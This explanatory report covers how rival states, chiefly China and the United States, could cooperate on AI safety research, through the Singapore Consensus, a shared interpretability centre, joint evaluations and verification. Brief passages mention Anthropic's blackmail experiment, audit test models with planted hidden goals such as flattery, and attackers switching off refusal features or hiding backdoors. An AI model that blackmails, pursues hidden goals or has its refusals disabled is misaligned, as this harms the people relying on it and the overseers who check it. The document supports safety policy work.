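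The laboratory could avoid asking for weights by training its own frontier models. Its researchers would then have full white-box access and complete training records, which outsiders almost never get. But this would be by far the most expensive version. It would also give thieves another target, and the laboratory's members might be tempted to use the models to compete.

Interpretability would benefit more from a shared centre with permanent staff and large computers that runs other people's models and makes its results available to anyone. It could start with open-weight models and add closed ones as developers agreed to provide secure access. The centre would be a larger, international version of NDIF, and the European feasibility study suggests that some of the groundwork exists.

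Security research fits the CERN model less well. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keeps it out of military work, but a security laboratory shouldn't publish a new way to steal model weights, and states would want their intelligence agencies to know about it. A smaller centre with restricted membership could test defences and share them with developers, but making a careless company adopt them would still require a minimum standard.

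Any version would take time to set up. CERN's first accelerator started up four years after governments signed its convention. Google DeepMind had to train new dictionaries for Gemma within two years of releasing the first set, so an AI laboratory that took four years to open would have to plan for models that don't exist yet. Its founders would also have to decide where to put the computers, who could inspect them and whether China and the United States could both be members. If both joined, they would need to agree in advance on which research to do together.

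## Agreeing on priorities between rival states: the Singapore Consensus

Scientists from China, the United States and other countries wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety problems they want researchers to work on. The first edition came out in 2025 and the second in July 2026. Anyone can read the list, and a government can use it to find projects that specialists in a rival state also think worthwhile. But it provides no funding, and nobody has to act on it.

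Rival states also need to know which of these problems they can safely work on together, because a joint project could strengthen the other side's models or reveal a secret. Shared safety standards and methods for checking each other's claims look like the easiest to start with. It is harder to judge whether rivals can safely collaborate on interpretability, and the second edition expresses more doubt about its value than the first.

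### How the scientists reached agreement

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft from a committee of eight. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Singapore Consensus* that the committee started from the first International AI Safety Report and from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several revisions.

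Two of the eight committee members worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing and three at American universities. The wider group included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. They took part in a personal capacity.

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 people, this time from 13 countries. Chinese institutions played a larger part than at the first. Four of the 14 steering committee members worked at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. A fifth came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation that also supplied one of the three lead writers. The list of contributors, which had nobody from a large Chinese technology company in 2025, included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei in 2026. Their involvement matters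 because some of these companies train the models that the research studies.

The Chinese and US governments were less evenly represented. The 2026 contributors include two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within China's industry ministry. Neither edition lists any contributor as affiliated with a US federal agency, so an American official who receives the list of priorities can't assume that anyone in the US government helped write it.

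Singapore organised both meetings, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority helped to coordinate the writing. Singapore paid only for two conferences and some staff time, and every funder can use the resulting research priorities.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on which priorities belong on the list, but acknowledge that not everyone agrees on how to rank them. A funder with money for three projects will learn from the list that dozens of topics matter but get less help in choosing among them. Bengio and colleagues also note that the contributors wrote in English and represent only some parts of the world.

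### What changed in a year

Both editions cover interpretability under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Tegmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". They hoped that sufficiently thorough methods could help a developer argue that a system is safe. They also asked for methods that find and fix flaws better than black-box methods.

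In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that it is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" these techniques offer. In their view, the main goal of the research is now to find out whether new techniques have practical advantages over existing ones for diagnosing and editing models.

This doubt fits the results for Gemma Scope and AuditBench, where simpler methods did better. But the probes that beat the dictionaries also read activations, so the results are stronger evidence against elaborate methods than against looking inside a model at all. Bengio and colleagues also note that some developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor running models.

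Anthropic's blackmail experiment, published in the same month as the second edition, is better evidence of unique value, because researchers could hardly have measured the effect of the model's suspicion from its answers alone.

The 2026 edition also sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control, and names the most urgent research in each. These lists include readable chains of thought and secure access for outside evaluators, but not interpretability. An official who reads only this part will find no reason to fund interpretability. The main text gives one, but it is a stronger argument for carefully comparing methods than for building new tools.

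The two editions use nearly the same words on secure evaluation, and both describe double-blind testing as the ideal. The 2026 edition adds that organisations are not using all the secure methods already possible. Google DeepMind and its partners reported their double-blind pilot the following month, so at least one developer had begun to use more of these methods.

The passages on hardware differ more. Tegmark and colleagues described chips that could report who is running what, and chips that could block or halt a job that fails an authentication check. The 2026 passage concentrates on attestations, which it says could help states verify each other's promises without exposing trade secrets. A state may find this easier to accept, since a chip that reports on its work gives a rival less power than one that can stop that work. But the passage begins "Given trusted hardware", a condition that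 China and the United States would find hard to meet.

### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus argue that rivals can share some safety research even while they compete, and call such research an "area of mutual interest". They compare these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share aviation safety information because a crash harms the whole industry's reputation.

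The first edition gives risk thresholds and records of serious incidents as examples. It also suggests that a company or country may want to warn others when it discovers that a new system could help criminals anywhere. But it says that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. The second edition adds protections for open-weight models, which spread across borders once released, and hardware that can verify agreements.

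The definition of an area of mutual interest also changed. In 2025 it meant research that developers would find it in their own interest to share, while in 2026 it meant research on which they could collaborate with "minimal downside risks". The newer definition is easier to meet, because research can be harmless to share without anybody having a reason to fund it.

Suppose a safety method costs a state 10 to develop and is worth 6 to it for its own models. If it shares the method, it gains another 3 because its rival's models become less likely to cause an accident that crosses borders, and it loses 1 because the rival catches up a little. Once the method exists, sharing it is worthwhile. But the state's total gain is only 8, so it won't spend 10 to develop the method. The rival would gain 6 from using it, which brings their combined gain to 14, but they will get the method only if they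 share the cost.

The comparison with aircraft makers also has limits. Two rival states might each fear that the other will use shared information to attack it, a fear Boeing doesn't have when it shares an accident report with Airbus. Whether sharing has little downside therefore depends on what the states share.

### Four ways cooperation could go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues examine this question for technical AI safety work. They note that rivals have often cooperated on dangerous technology when it served their interests. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

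They describe four risks of doing the same with AI safety research:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in the power grid that a team would need to know in order to estimate the danger from AI cyberattacks.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

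Cooperation can raise capabilities on both sides. Microsoft, for example, opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research around the world. The laboratory's first head later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company.

Bucknall and colleagues then assess four kinds of work. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared software and computers. Evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave. The table summarizes their discussion.

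| Kind of work | More capable AI everywhere | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the checks cover only claims both sides already know | Inspectors might see chips and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Little risk if they write down existing knowledge | Little risk | Little risk outside national security topics | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to their own advantage |
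| Infrastructure | Possible, since safety tools and computers have other uses | Less likely, since all partners can use it | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase high scores | Methods for getting the best out of a model also improve it | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests on real models |

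"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise against cooperation in those two areas. It suggests reducing the risks by developing verification software in public and paying people who find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see.

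Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite Bucknall and colleagues when they name certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas of mutual interest. The paper supports the first two, but it rates evaluations as one of the harder areas because so much depends on what is being tested. A joint test of whether models give biased answers would be fairly safe, but a joint test of cyberattacks could show each side what the other knows about breaking into networks.

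The paper isn't an independent check either, since several of its contributors, including Bengio, also worked on the Singapore Consensus. All of them worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might judge the same risks differently. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area for later research, so a low risk score doesn't mean a project is worth doing.

Standards for protecting model weights show why the benefits matter. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop shared standards without revealing their own defences, as they have done for cryptography. Weight security is a weakest-link good, so a common minimum standard would be valuable. Each state would want its rival to keep dangerous weights away from terrorists. But its own intelligence service may hope to steal those weights, and an effective standard would stop it too. This conflict of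 interest would remain even if all four risks were low.

### Where interpretability would fall

Interpretability isn't one of the four areas in the paper. The paper's four risks can still be used to assess it, but the judgements here extend the method and are not findings by Bucknall and colleagues.

The safety-capability paradox applies here too, because safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. This risk varies with the result, so a state that wanted to avoid it would choose research on detecting faults over research on how models learn.

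If the partners publish their results, each can use them, but the less experienced side gains more from working together. Training a large set of dictionaries requires handling petabytes of activations, and engineers who learn to do that could apply the skill to training models. The partners could limit this transfer of skills by working separately and exchanging only finished results, but they would lose much of the benefit of collaboration.

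The risk to secrets depends mostly on the model. Two states that study an open-weight model reveal nothing secret about it, because both can already download it. If they study a closed model, at least one of them has to give the other some access to its weights. The research topic also matters, even for an open model, because judging whether a feature really represents a step in making a nerve agent requires knowing the correct step.

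Opportunities for harm are a particular problem when one side builds tools for both. Suppose a state trains a dictionary of features and leaves out those that would expose a hidden goal. Its partner would have trouble proving that this was deliberate, because dictionaries trained in good faith also miss many features. Research on the features behind refusals could also help an attacker switch those features off.

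By this test, the safest joint project would be to build the larger collection of test models that auditors need, some with planted goals and some without. AuditBench already includes models based on Meta's Llama and on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each side could plant harmless habits, such as flattery, in some of the models and keep secret which models had which habits until the other side finished its audit. This would resemble the shared test questions that Bucknall and colleagues consider low-risk, and it would help answer the question in the 2026 Singapore Consensus about the practical value of interpretability.

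### What the scientists in Venice asked for

Some of the same people had already asked governments to pay for such work. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, among the participants. The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the statement that called AI safety a global public good.

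*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) proposes that states prepare together for AI emergencies. It also proposes that each state require developers to make a high-confidence case that a model is safe before they release it, if its capabilities pass certain thresholds, and that independent auditors check these cases.

The third proposal was for research that would let states check safety claims by developers and possibly by other states. IT-Online reports that the scientists wanted researchers around the world to do this work, with money from many governments and philanthropists, so that the results would be independent and credible. Shared funding would also remove a reason for distrust, because if one state paid for the only method of checking an agreement, its rival would have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

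The request for research has had some influence on later writing. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting when they treat verification as a candidate for cooperation, and both editions of the Singapore Consensus include verification. Bengio, Yao and Zhang all sat on the 2026 steering committee. The dialogue met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and issued another statement urging international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

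The Singapore Consensus has had less influence on who funds the research. The Alignment Project is the closest match, but its public money comes from allied countries (the UK, Canada and Australia), and it also takes money from AI companies whose claims a verification method would have to check.

The EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois law on audits have taken parts of the second proposal further, but neither lets one state check another.

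### Joint statements and joint work

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties state shared views or pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. A declaration that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024 is an example of coordination, while the American and British institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model is an example of collaboration. Writing the Singapore Consensus was collaboration by this definition, but the goals agreed in it are for others to pursue separately.

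The group with the clearest record of joint experiments is a network of government institutes. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the members adopted the new name around the time of a meeting in San Diego and that the UK became coordinator. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

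The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used software that the British and Singaporean institutes had each built. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) notes that Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test and that Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency. So a country can contribute language skills and staff without paying for the whole test.

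The third test dealt with agents, whose mistakes are harder to spot than a chatbot's. An agent that books a flight correctly may still have sent the traveller's passport number to the wrong website, so a tester has to check each step as well as the result.

The third joint testing exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The UK, Singapore and Japan led again. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network published the results at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025. The United States belongs to the network but isn't among the nine participants UK AISI names.

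The main purpose was to improve the tests, not to rank the models. UK AISI describes the goal as working towards common best practices for testing agents. Small differences in method can change results greatly. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one that allows five will report 67%. Two governments with these figures might think they had tested different models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus asks evaluators to record such details, including the system's version, the method for drawing out its abilities and the definition of success.

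Once institutes agree on a method, they can use one another's results and free their own staff for other work. The network has also published a best-practices document, so countries outside it can use the methods too. China's absence still limits how much the tests can build trust between rivals. Chinese officials can read the published methods, but they didn't help design them and can't see for themselves how the members ran the tests.

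The other international bodies mostly produce reports or talks.

| Body | Part played by the US and China | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Researchers from both countries contribute | Reviews of existing research |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly created it | Scientific assessments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it | A proposal, as of November 2025 |
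| US–China dialogue | Both governments take part | Talks between officials |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 people write it, and representatives from over 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among those that nominated representatives. The list may be incomplete, and many of the writers work at American universities. The writers have full control over the content and make no policy recommendations. Their work gives rivals a common account of the evidence, which helps before any negotiation, but the report reviews research and doesn't set out a programme for doing it.

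*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes the UN General Assembly resolution that set up an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on governing AI. The advisory body that recommended such a panel wanted it to publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. That survey would be broader than the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on risks from the most capable models.

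Zeng and colleagues also report China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They wrote for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Chinese companies and universities and from abroad. They favour a global system centred on the UN and criticise technology export controls for leaving less room for cooperation. The United States uses such controls to keep advanced chips from China, so a new organisation would have to deal with a dispute that states can avoid when they agree only on a list of research topics.

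The American and Chinese governments have held direct talks less often. AI was on the agenda for the first time when their presidents met in 2023, and officials held talks specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

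An incident channel fits the Singapore idea of mutual interest well, but it requires governments to agree on what counts as an incident. A government might regard the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, as a domestic crime, a warning to every country or a trade secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should be told what. The two governments could write these without showing each other any model weights.

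Most joint research by Americans and Chinese takes place in universities, away from these meetings. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner on American papers about AI safety, although a large majority of those papers have no foreign co-author. The researchers must already check whether their partners are on sanctions lists and whether export rules restrict their subjects. Governments that want joint work on interpretability could begin by funding a few of these teams, on the condition that they use open-weight models and publish their code.
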